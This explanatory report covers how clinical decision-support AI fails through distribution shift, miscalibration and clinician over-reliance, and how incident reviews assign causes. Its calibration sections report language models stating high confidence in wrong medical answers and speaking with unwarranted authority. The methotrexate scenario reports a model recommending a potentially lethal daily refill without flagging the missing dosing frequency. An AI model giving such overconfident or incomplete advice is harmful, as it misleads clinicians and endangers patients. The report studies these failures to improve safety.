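# How failures combine in clinical decision-support AI, and how incident reviews assign their causes

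## What do clinical decision-support tools do, and where can they fail?

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a risk score, an alert, a suggested diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular patient. The clinician then decides what to do with it. Many current tools use machine learning. Developers fit a model to the records of past patients and use it to make estimates for new ones.

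Three kinds of failure recur in clinical decision support. The first is distribution shift, where the patients or the data change and the model can make errors as a result. The second is overconfidence, where the output can show more certainty than the model's past accuracy supports. The third is over-reliance, where the clinician can follow wrong output without checking it enough. All three can occur in the same case, which makes it hard to determine afterwards what went wrong.

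### Three kinds of tool

Some tools run in the background of the health record. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-record company Epic Systems, estimates the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It scores emergency and hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high enough score sets off an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025.

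Image-reading tools analyse scans, slides and photographs. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, software graded each mammogram by risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read those graded low or intermediate and two read those graded high, all with decision support from the software. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared this with the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

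The newest kind of decision-support tool is a language model that clinicians consult in words. At 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, staff could press a button in the health record to send the visit's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned written feedback on diagnosis and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these exchanges.

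The scale is much larger in the United States. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the questions bear on clinical decisions, and many fall outside the asker's own field. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. Surgeons are presumably least equipped to notice a wrong answer on those topics.

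Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses a medical image remains a regulated medical device. Other software can fall outside that category if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This review is a safeguard, but clinicians are unlikely to have time for it when a decision is critical and time-sensitive, so software for such decisions does not qualify.

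### From the patient's data to the outcome

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia is on a ward that uses the sepsis score. In the recording step, a nurse charts her temperature and breathing rate, the laboratory returns her blood count, and a doctor enters diagnoses and orders. Anything staff do not chart, or chart late, is missing from every later step.

Software then maps the charted entries to the model's inputs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second Epic model's inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures.

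Distribution shift enters during recording and input. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a routine update to the record system that changes how a variable is defined, while the model stays the same. The patients can change too. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model because COVID-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising spurious alerts. If the woman had arrived that month with a fever from the virus, her score could have been misleading even if the nurse had charted everything correctly.

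The model turns the inputs into an output, such as a score of 42. This step can introduce overconfidence, because the score looks the same whether the developers' data held thousands of similar patients or almost none. A language model can also explicitly state too much confidence in its answer. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. In the main analysis, the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients no worse than the specialists did, within the study's margin, but its confidence score did not reliably indicate when it was right.

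The tool then displays its output as an alert, a coloured number or a paragraph of fluent advice. This display can make the output seem more certain than it is, for example by not showing that half the inputs were missing. The FDA guidance recommends that software show clinicians any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, so that they can judge how much to rely on the recommendation.

The clinician then decides whether to follow the tool's advice, and can err by relying on it too much or by failing to follow sound advice. In a later randomised trial of the Kenyan tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that carried the tool's most serious warning. They rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored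 232, and the experts found the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Because most of the advice was sound, many of those unjustified choices must have been failures to follow it.

The last steps are the action (cultures and antibiotics for the woman, or another night of observation) and the outcome. The recorded outcome also depends on what the clinician did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the record showed signs of organ damage, a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody suspects infection or orders a culture, a patient with sepsis is not counted as a missed case.

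### How to measure whether a tool works

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79. This means that about 79% of the time, a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated will have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not.

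A tool is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it assigns 100 patients a 20% risk and 20 of them have the outcome, it is well calibrated at that level; if 10 do, it overstates the risk. Overconfidence is a calibration failure, as when a tool attaches 90% certainty to a set of diagnoses and 70% of them prove correct. It is a property of a group of predictions, so a single wrong answer at 90% does not establish it. A model can also discriminate well and be poorly calibrated, since halving every probability it produces would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

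A hospital turns a score into an alert by setting the threshold at which the alert fires. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the alert catches, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. At one threshold, the intensive-care model had a sensitivity of 26.6% and a positive predictive value of 25.1%, in a setting where 2.8% of cases deteriorated. In 10,000 such cases, the alert would catch about 74 of the 280 that deteriorate, miss about 206, and fire wrongly more than 220 times. A lower threshold would catch more of the deteriorating cases but raise more false alarms.

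Wong and colleagues' study of four health systems shows how much these measures can differ for one product. For each site, the researchers identified the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Site | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
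| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

With thresholds set this way, a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Some difference is expected because each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. MetroHealth has the best ranking but only the third-best positive predictive value, largely because sepsis was rarest there. These values are the percentage of flagged patients who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. Of individual scores above the threshold, only 2% to 4% came within four hours of sepsis.

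Which performance measure matters most depends on how clinicians use the output. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, prioritizes missed cases for a sepsis alert. For a score of the risk of dying in intensive care, it prioritizes calibration, because doctors use the number itself when discussing treatment goals with families. A hospital that compares tools by AUROC alone may choose the less useful one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records of 85,160 patient encounters at NewYork-Presbyterian's hospitals to show that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can do less good when staff have limited capacity to respond to alerts.

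### Automation bias, anchoring and the tool that gives no warning

Over-reliance covers two habits that are easily confused. Automation bias is accepting a tool's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning, without checking adequately. Anchoring is making a final judgement that stays too close to the first value or suggestion seen, which can happen even when the person has thought hard about the case.

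In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate shown. A common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. They recorded automation bias when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. That total includes estimates made when the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher.

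For anchoring, a standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the expert's own estimate is 20%, the tool suggests 28% and the expert settles on 24%. The weight is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, and no harm follows because 24% is still below the threshold. If the tool suggests 40% instead, the same weight takes the expert to 30%, which is above the threshold and counts as automation bias. The expert gave the advice the same weight both times, but the tool's error was larger in the second case. A weight of 0.5 is not a fault in itself. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. Anchoring becomes a problem when people give bad advice as much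 weight as good advice.

A clinician makes an error of commission by acting on a tool's wrong advice, such as giving a drug it should not have recommended. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. Omissions are easy to underrate because they leave no alert in the record to question, and there are many opportunities for them. At a sensitivity of 60%, 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis get no alert beforehand. In Michigan the true figure may be worse. Following Epic's recommendation, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients whose blood count was not yet back, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases there. If those patients are counted as unflagged, the alert catches about 42 in 100 cases, and a nurse who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance will be wrong about the other 58.

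### What an incident review is for

An incident review is a structured inquiry into an event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons reconstruct a case that went badly and look for ways to improve practice. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for clinical AI. Reviewers would preserve the input, the output, the model version and any logs, and trace where risk entered on the way from the patient's data to the clinical consequence.

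Monitoring tracks a model's average performance, calibration or input data over many patients. It can reveal that a tool has got worse, but it rarely explains a single case. A sepsis alert with a steady sensitivity of 60% will show no problem on a monitoring chart, even though it misses 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Anyone reviewing one of those missed cases would have to ask why nobody else on the ward recognised the infection. Likewise, one terrible case is weak evidence that the model has deteriorated.

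Legal liability is a separate matter. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether someone breached a duty to the patient and whether the breach caused the harm, because someone may have to pay damages. The review that Mui and colleagues describe does not begin by determining fault. They want it to hold people accountable without blaming them, so each review ends with a corrective action and a named owner. Legal claims can still affect reviews, because staff speak less freely if their words may be used in court. Mui and colleagues note that in the United States, review materials may qualify for legal protection as patient safety work product.

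One test case, a written scenario involving no real patient, shows why the search for a single cause tends to fail. A 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, new to the practice, asks her doctor to refill methotrexate. Her old clinic's records give the dose, 10 mg, but not how often she takes it. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use. Methotrexate for arthritis is normally taken weekly, and taking it daily can kill. The language model had instructions to name any missing information that mattered, but it recommended the daily refill with routine monitoring.

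Suppose a doctor had signed that prescription and the patient had died. An investigator could apply the but-for test by checking whether the patient would still have died if one cause had been absent. The death would probably not have occurred if the old clinic's record had been complete or if the model had given a warning, and it would certainly not have occurred if the doctor had questioned the word "daily". Each of these failures therefore passes the test, but none was enough alone to cause the death. Mui and colleagues call it a false choice to attribute such an event entirely to the AI system or entirely to the clinician. Proving that the algorithm contributed to the death does not disprove that the clinician should have caught the error, or the reverse.

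## Why do models become wrong, and stay confident, when patients or data change?

A predictive model's estimates stay accurate only while patients and recording practices remain similar enough to those in the developers' data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* groups possible changes by source. Technology changes when a hospital buys new scanners, laboratory tests or record software. Population and setting change when a model moves to a new clinic or a new treatment arrives. Behaviour changes when doctors order tests at different times, or code diagnoses differently because the payment rules have changed. These categories help a hospital work out who is likely to know about a change.

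### Four kinds of shift

Let X stand for a patient's recorded inputs and Y for the outcome, such as having a disease or not. The probability of meeting a patient with a particular X and Y can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is the patient mix and P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), which the model estimates, is the risk for a patient with particular inputs. P(X|Y) describes how patients with and without the disease look in the data.

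When the patient mix shifts, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, an urban hospital that takes over rural practices will see different patients, even if the same symptoms and test results still carry the same risk. A model that estimated risk correctly for every kind of patient would be unaffected, but developers' data cover some kinds of patient much better than others. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Patient mix probably does not explain the whole difference, because two such hospitals also treat patients and record their data differently.

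When outcome frequency shifts, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Influenza causes much the same fever and cough in July as in January, but a person with those symptoms is far more likely to have influenza in January. A model fitted to winter data will therefore overstate the risk in summer.

The relation P(Y|X) can also change for reasons unrelated to how common the disease is. Once doctors prescribed statins widely, people of a given age, blood pressure and cholesterol level had a lower risk of heart disease than before. A cardiovascular model that Finlayson and colleagues cite became significantly miscalibrated over time, and wide statin use was the best explanation. COVID-19 likewise changed the relation between fever and sepsis for the model at Michigan.

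In the fourth kind of shift, the patients and their risks stay the same, but the recorded X no longer means what it did. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance dropped suddenly when the data software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, because MetaVision recorded identical measurements slightly differently. After researchers modified the data input, the model worked with both products. Routine updates can cause the same fault in variable mapping, the step that matches fields in the record to the model's inputs. Changes in coding can affect many inputs at once. When the United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next version of the international diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately shifted in frequency by more than 20% in claims data from more than 18 million adults.

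Inputs can also carry information about staff and equipment. One hip-fracture detector relied heavily on the brand and model of the X-ray scanner, and its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared images matched on such details. In another study, the timing of the order mattered more to the prediction than the result did for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital adds such a test to a routine order set, scores can rise for patients no doctor was worried about.

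The recorded outcome can change too. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among patients with sepsis fell. Someone who saw only those figures could mistake the effects of a billing change for a real surge in severe sepsis or an improvement in care.

### Why confidence does not fall on unfamiliar data

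An invented model with a single input shows the problem. It estimates the risk of sepsis from blood lactate, in millimoles per litre:

log-odds of sepsis = −4 + lactate

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability. A patient with a lactate of 2 has log-odds of −2, which is a risk of about 12%. If a software update starts sending lactate in milligrams per decilitre, the same blood sample arrives as 18, the log-odds becomes 14, and the displayed risk is above 99.999%. The formula does not depend on how many past patients had a lactate of 18, so the model becomes more confident as the input moves further from its data.

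A tree-based model, by contrast, sorts patients into groups at cut-off points taken from the training data. It would put this patient in the group with the highest lactates and display the risk of someone severely ill. An image classifier usually divides a total probability of 1 among the diagnoses its developers allowed. If the only options are melanoma and harmless mole, the two probabilities for a photograph of a carpet still add up to 1, and one of them may be very high.

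Training does little to prevent a model from being confidently wrong when patients or data change. Developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit the patients in the training data, and nothing penalizes it for being too confident about other patients. Its probabilities also don't indicate how much evidence the developers had about a given kind of patient.

Patients or data can change without the inputs looking unusual. A fever of 39 degrees in April 2020 was well within the range of any sepsis model's training data. The model's estimate was based on plenty of data, but the data came from before the pandemic.

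### Calibration error, calibration slope and good ranking

Calibration error measures the average gap between stated confidence and results. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that proved correct:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

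Suppose a tool gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

This average does not show the pattern of the errors. For that, researchers fit a line to the log-odds:

log-odds of the observed risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Here a is the intercept and b is the calibration slope, and a well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low, while a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. The intercept shows whether the model understates or overstates risk overall.

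*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports a thyroid cancer model that had an AUROC close to 0.90 on outside patients but a calibration slope of 0.304. If the intercept were 0, a stated risk of 90% would correspond to a true risk of about 66%, and a stated 10% to about 34%. The model also overstated risk overall, with only 61 events for every 100 it predicted. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports a model that understated risk for patients recovering from aortic repair. Its slope of 0.859 was not significantly different from 1, but its intercept was 1.633. If the slope is taken as 1, a stated 20% corresponds to a true risk of about 56%.

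Both models could still rank patients, because errors that keep patients in the same order do not affect the AUROC. According to *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a hospital can use an uncalibrated model to decide whom to review first, or at a fixed cut-off that researchers have tested on outside data, but it cannot assume that a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk.

### When the disease becomes rarer

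Suppose that developers calibrate a model at a hospital where 20% of patients have a disease, and a second hospital where 5% have it adopts the model. Patients with the disease look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, so P(X|Y) is unchanged. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the correct risk at each hospital:

odds of disease given X = [P(X|disease) ÷ P(X|no disease)] × odds of disease before seeing X

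The term in square brackets is the strength of the evidence, which is the same at both hospitals. Only the starting odds differ. They are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 at the first hospital and 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526 at the second. Every patient's odds should therefore be multiplied by 0.0526 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.21. A displayed risk of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.21, so the corrected risk is 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or about 17%.

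| Risk displayed | True risk at the second hospital |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 65% |

Because P(X|Y) is unchanged, the model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, and its AUROC is the same. But a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would treat many patients whose true risk is far lower.

Real moves between populations rarely fit the odds adjustment this well. Epic's End of Life Care Index scores adults from 0 to 100 for the risk of dying within a year. Epic chose the high-risk cut-off, 45, so that 25% of patients above it would die, in a population where about 1.5% died. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) followed 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer, 23% of whom died within a year. The odds adjustment gives an expected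 death rate of about 87% for the high scorers in this group, but the actual rate was 38%.

The adjustment failed because P(X|Y) had changed. Among the cancer patients who survived the year, 30% also scored 45 or more, presumably because many of them had the abnormal results and long medication lists that indicate severe illness in a general population. The index also leaves out cancer stage, because health records do not store it reliably in structured form. Epic warns in its documentation that the score is not a calibrated probability and may work less well for cancer patients. A clinician who sees only "45" on a patient list cannot tell this from the number.

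### How well calibrated are the tools in use?

For most tools, nobody has published an answer. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use. Developers had assessed calibration for 32% of them and tested 27% on outside data, and 13% had been updated since going into use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. It could not analyse calibration because most of the studies had not reported it. It could compare how well the models ranked patients, and for three of them the pooled AUROC was clearly below Epic's own figures. The end-of-life index, for example, scored 0.76 against Epic's 0.89.

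*Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that drifting calibration was consistently one of the first signs of failure. It also found that changes in workflow tracked the deterioration more closely than changes in the patient population did. A hospital that monitors only its patients' ages and diagnoses may therefore miss the workflow changes that give a more useful warning.

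Choosing a simpler model does not reliably solve the problem. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, kept calibration slopes near the ideal of 1 on data from later periods, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But in another cited study of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression had a slope as high as 1.567.

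### What a language model's confidence means

A language model can seem confident in three ways, which often don't match. It computes an internal probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When asked, it can also write out a confidence level, such as "95% certain". And its prose usually sounds fluent and assured, whether or not the content is right.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured verbal confidence in six models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties, and then rated its certainty in each answer from 0 to 100.

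| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. GPT-4o, the model behind the Kenyan clinics' tool, had the largest calibration error. Calibration error varied more by subject than by model. Averaged across models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The researchers did not control for question difficulty, which could explain part of that gap. Examination questions also leave out much of what makes real consultations uncertain, such as missing notes, so calibration may be worse in practice.

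Calibration error counts excessive caution as well as overconfidence, so it does not support Boie and colleagues' suggestion that an error of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. Even a calibration error of zero does not mean that a model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time would have zero error if it reported 90% confidence in every answer.

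*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested for that directly. The researchers put 2,522 US licensing questions to nine models in 2024 and recorded each model's verbal confidence and the internal probability of the letter it chose. Each model's typical verbal confidence was between 90 and 100. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, verbal confidence scored about 0.70 and internal probability 0.87. For Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, verbal confidence scored 0.51, close to chance, and internal probability 0.71.

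Internal probability is therefore the better signal, but it was also overconfident in most of the models. It was weakest on questions from mainland China's licensing examination, probably the least familiar material, where its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for another small model. It is also harder to interpret in a paragraph of advice than in a single-letter answer, because the probability of each word depends partly on how many other ways there are to phrase the same thing. Clinicians rarely see these probabilities, and Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither company's interface supplied them at the time.

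Clinicians do see the model's prose. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found almost no relation between models' self-rated certainty and their accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. The models reported high confidence in 88.4% of their most serious errors. The paper also notes that they stated wrong information with complete authority, where a doctor would usually hedge. It did not test how readers respond to that tone.

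### Models that transferred well

Some models keep working in new places. Duke University built Sepsis Watch using records from October 2014 to December 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, even though the hospitals were in another state, at least four years had passed, and the pandemic was under way.

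The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports that when the threshold was set separately at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 16% and 24% of alerts were correct, and the busiest department would have had about seven alerts a day. When the threshold was set so that 20% of alerts were correct, the share of cases caught ranged from 27% to 76% across departments. The department that caught only 27% had the highest AUROC.

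This is good evidence that a model can still rank patients well after a large change of setting. The stated measures cover ranking and alerts but not calibration, so they don't show whether the model's probabilities were still accurate. The study was also retrospective, so no clinician at Summa acted on the scores. Valan and colleagues attribute the result to the diversity of the training data, in which 30% of patients were Black. That may have helped, but a test of one model cannot rule out other explanations, such as vital signs and laboratory results meaning much the same thing in both places.

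Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, also performed about as well on average as it had in Epic's own tests. Its pooled AUROC was 0.79 in the review by Patel and colleagues, compared with 0.80 in Epic's tests. But individual studies ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the average is a poor guide to how well the index will perform at any one hospital.

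### Recalibration, detection and abstention

Recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing the underlying model. The simplest version refits a and b in the calibration equation on recent local patients. In the example of the rarer disease, b stays at 1 and a becomes the logarithm of 0.21, about −1.56, which corrects every probability. *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* proposes that staff check the ratio of observed to expected events at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and update the correction when the ratio drifts by 20%. They would retrain the whole model only if there was evidence of a deeper shift.

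A check on that ratio alone can miss serious errors. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* tested a model on 140 outside patients and found no substantial error in the average risk. But the slope was 0.464, so the estimates were much too high for high-risk patients and much too low for low-risk patients. These errors cancelled out in the average, so a 20% alarm might not have sounded.

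Recalibration of this kind also cannot correct how the model ranks patients. If a mapping fault sends the wrong lactate into a model with many inputs, the wrong patients will have the highest scores. Refitting a and b will correct only the average, which may make the fault harder to notice. Recalibration also requires enough patients with known outcomes, and for a one-year mortality score those outcomes take a year to arrive. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local tuning of its newer sepsis model.

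Those outcomes may reflect the tool's influence. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that Sepsis Watch can prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis. Some of these patients would not have developed it anyway, but for others the treatment may have prevented it. Both groups are recorded as treated patients without sepsis, so a model refitted to those records could learn that patients who benefited from an alert were at low risk.

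Out-of-distribution detection checks the inputs instead. Software compares each new patient with the training data and flags large differences, such as a value many standard deviations from the average. Because it needs no outcomes, it can work on the first day. It would catch the lactate of 18 immediately, but it would miss the effect of statins, and fever in the pandemic, because each input still looked normal and only its relation to the outcome had changed. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a new scanner produces images that look different but that the model reads correctly. For changes of record system, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing the variable mapping beforehand and monitoring inputs and outputs closely afterwards. It also suggests running a model in a new setting before clinicians see its scores, which can reveal a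 changed relation between inputs and outcomes if the trial lasts long enough for outcomes to be known.

Abstention means that the tool withholds an answer when its confidence is below a set level. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 89% of the licensing questions correctly. At the best cut-off for internal probability, 13% of its wrong answers and 79% of its right ones were above the cut-off. In 1,000 questions, the tool would therefore withhold about 96 wrong answers and let 14 through, but it would also withhold about 187 right ones. A higher cut-off would stop more wrong answers and withhold more right ones, so the best level depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do and whether someone else is available to answer.

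The researchers chose that cut-off on the same questions they used to test it. A hospital has to choose one in advance, and the same confidence may correspond to a different error rate when its patients change. Abstention also does not catch errors made with high confidence. The patient whose lactate arrived in the wrong units had a displayed risk above 99.999%, which would pass any cut-off a hospital is likely to set.

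## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

When a tool's output is wrong, the clinician may be the last person able to catch the error. In experiments that compared clinicians' answers with and without a tool's advice, those who had been right switched to a wrong suggestion in roughly 14% to 35% of cases. Other published figures for over-reliance range from 0.2% of decisions to a 60-point fall in accuracy. These figures vary mostly because researchers count different things, set different tasks and test tools that are wrong at different rates.

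### How experiments isolate over-reliance

If a clinician and a tool give the same wrong answer, the tool may have misled the clinician, or the case may have been hard for both. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what the clinician would have answered without the tool.

The most direct method is to record a clinician's judgement before showing the advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, the dermatologists saw an AI rating beside their own and could change their answer. A change at that point is very probably due to the advice. But people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it, so the method may understate the influence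 of a tool that shows its advice from the start.

Researchers can also have the same clinicians read the same cases twice, weeks apart, once with the tool and once without. Rosbach and colleagues did this with their tumour-cell estimates. The gap removes the problem of clinicians sticking to an answer they have just committed to, but people do not always give the same answer on a second look at a hard image, so some of the changes are unrelated to the tool.

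A good tool is seldom wrong, so a study might need thousands of cases to collect enough mistakes. Many researchers therefore plant errors. Küper and colleagues randomly chose 5 of the 24 lesions and made the AI wrong on those. Researchers can then control how many errors there are and how serious they are, but the experiment is less realistic. A real tool's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard, while randomly planted ones are just as likely to fall on easy cases.

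Trials that randomise access to a tool test the broader question of whether clinicians do better with it than without it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model and the others only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. Either the physicians asked the model poor questions or they disregarded good answers. The trial cannot show how often they followed wrong advice, because diagnoses the model improved and diagnoses it made worse offset each other in the average.

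### The two rates that matter

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. Researchers often measure both with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out formally. Both rates leave out cases where the clinician and the tool were both right or both wrong at the start:

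adoption of correct advice = (clinician wrong at first, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (clinician wrong at first, advice right)

retention of correct answers = (clinician right at first, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (clinician right at first, advice wrong)

The technical names for adoption and retention are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who used advice perfectly would score 100% on both. Someone who always copied the tool would score 100% on adoption and 0% on retention, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse, so the two rates need to be read together.

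In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists gave up a correct answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. They kept the correct answer in the other 487 (86%). When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they adopted the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

The scoring explains part of the low adoption rate. For a malignant lesion, only ratings above 60 counted as correct. A dermatologist who first chose 30, saw an AI rating of 80 and moved to 55 had gone halfway towards the advice but was still marked wrong. The scoring could also exaggerate harm, since a move from 65 to 58 counted as giving up a correct answer even though the dermatologist still leaned towards malignant.

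Adoption can be much higher with other tools and tasks. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found an adoption rate of 64% and a retention rate of 65% among 46 physicians using a language model that cites its sources.

### A trial with errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in using AI would still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

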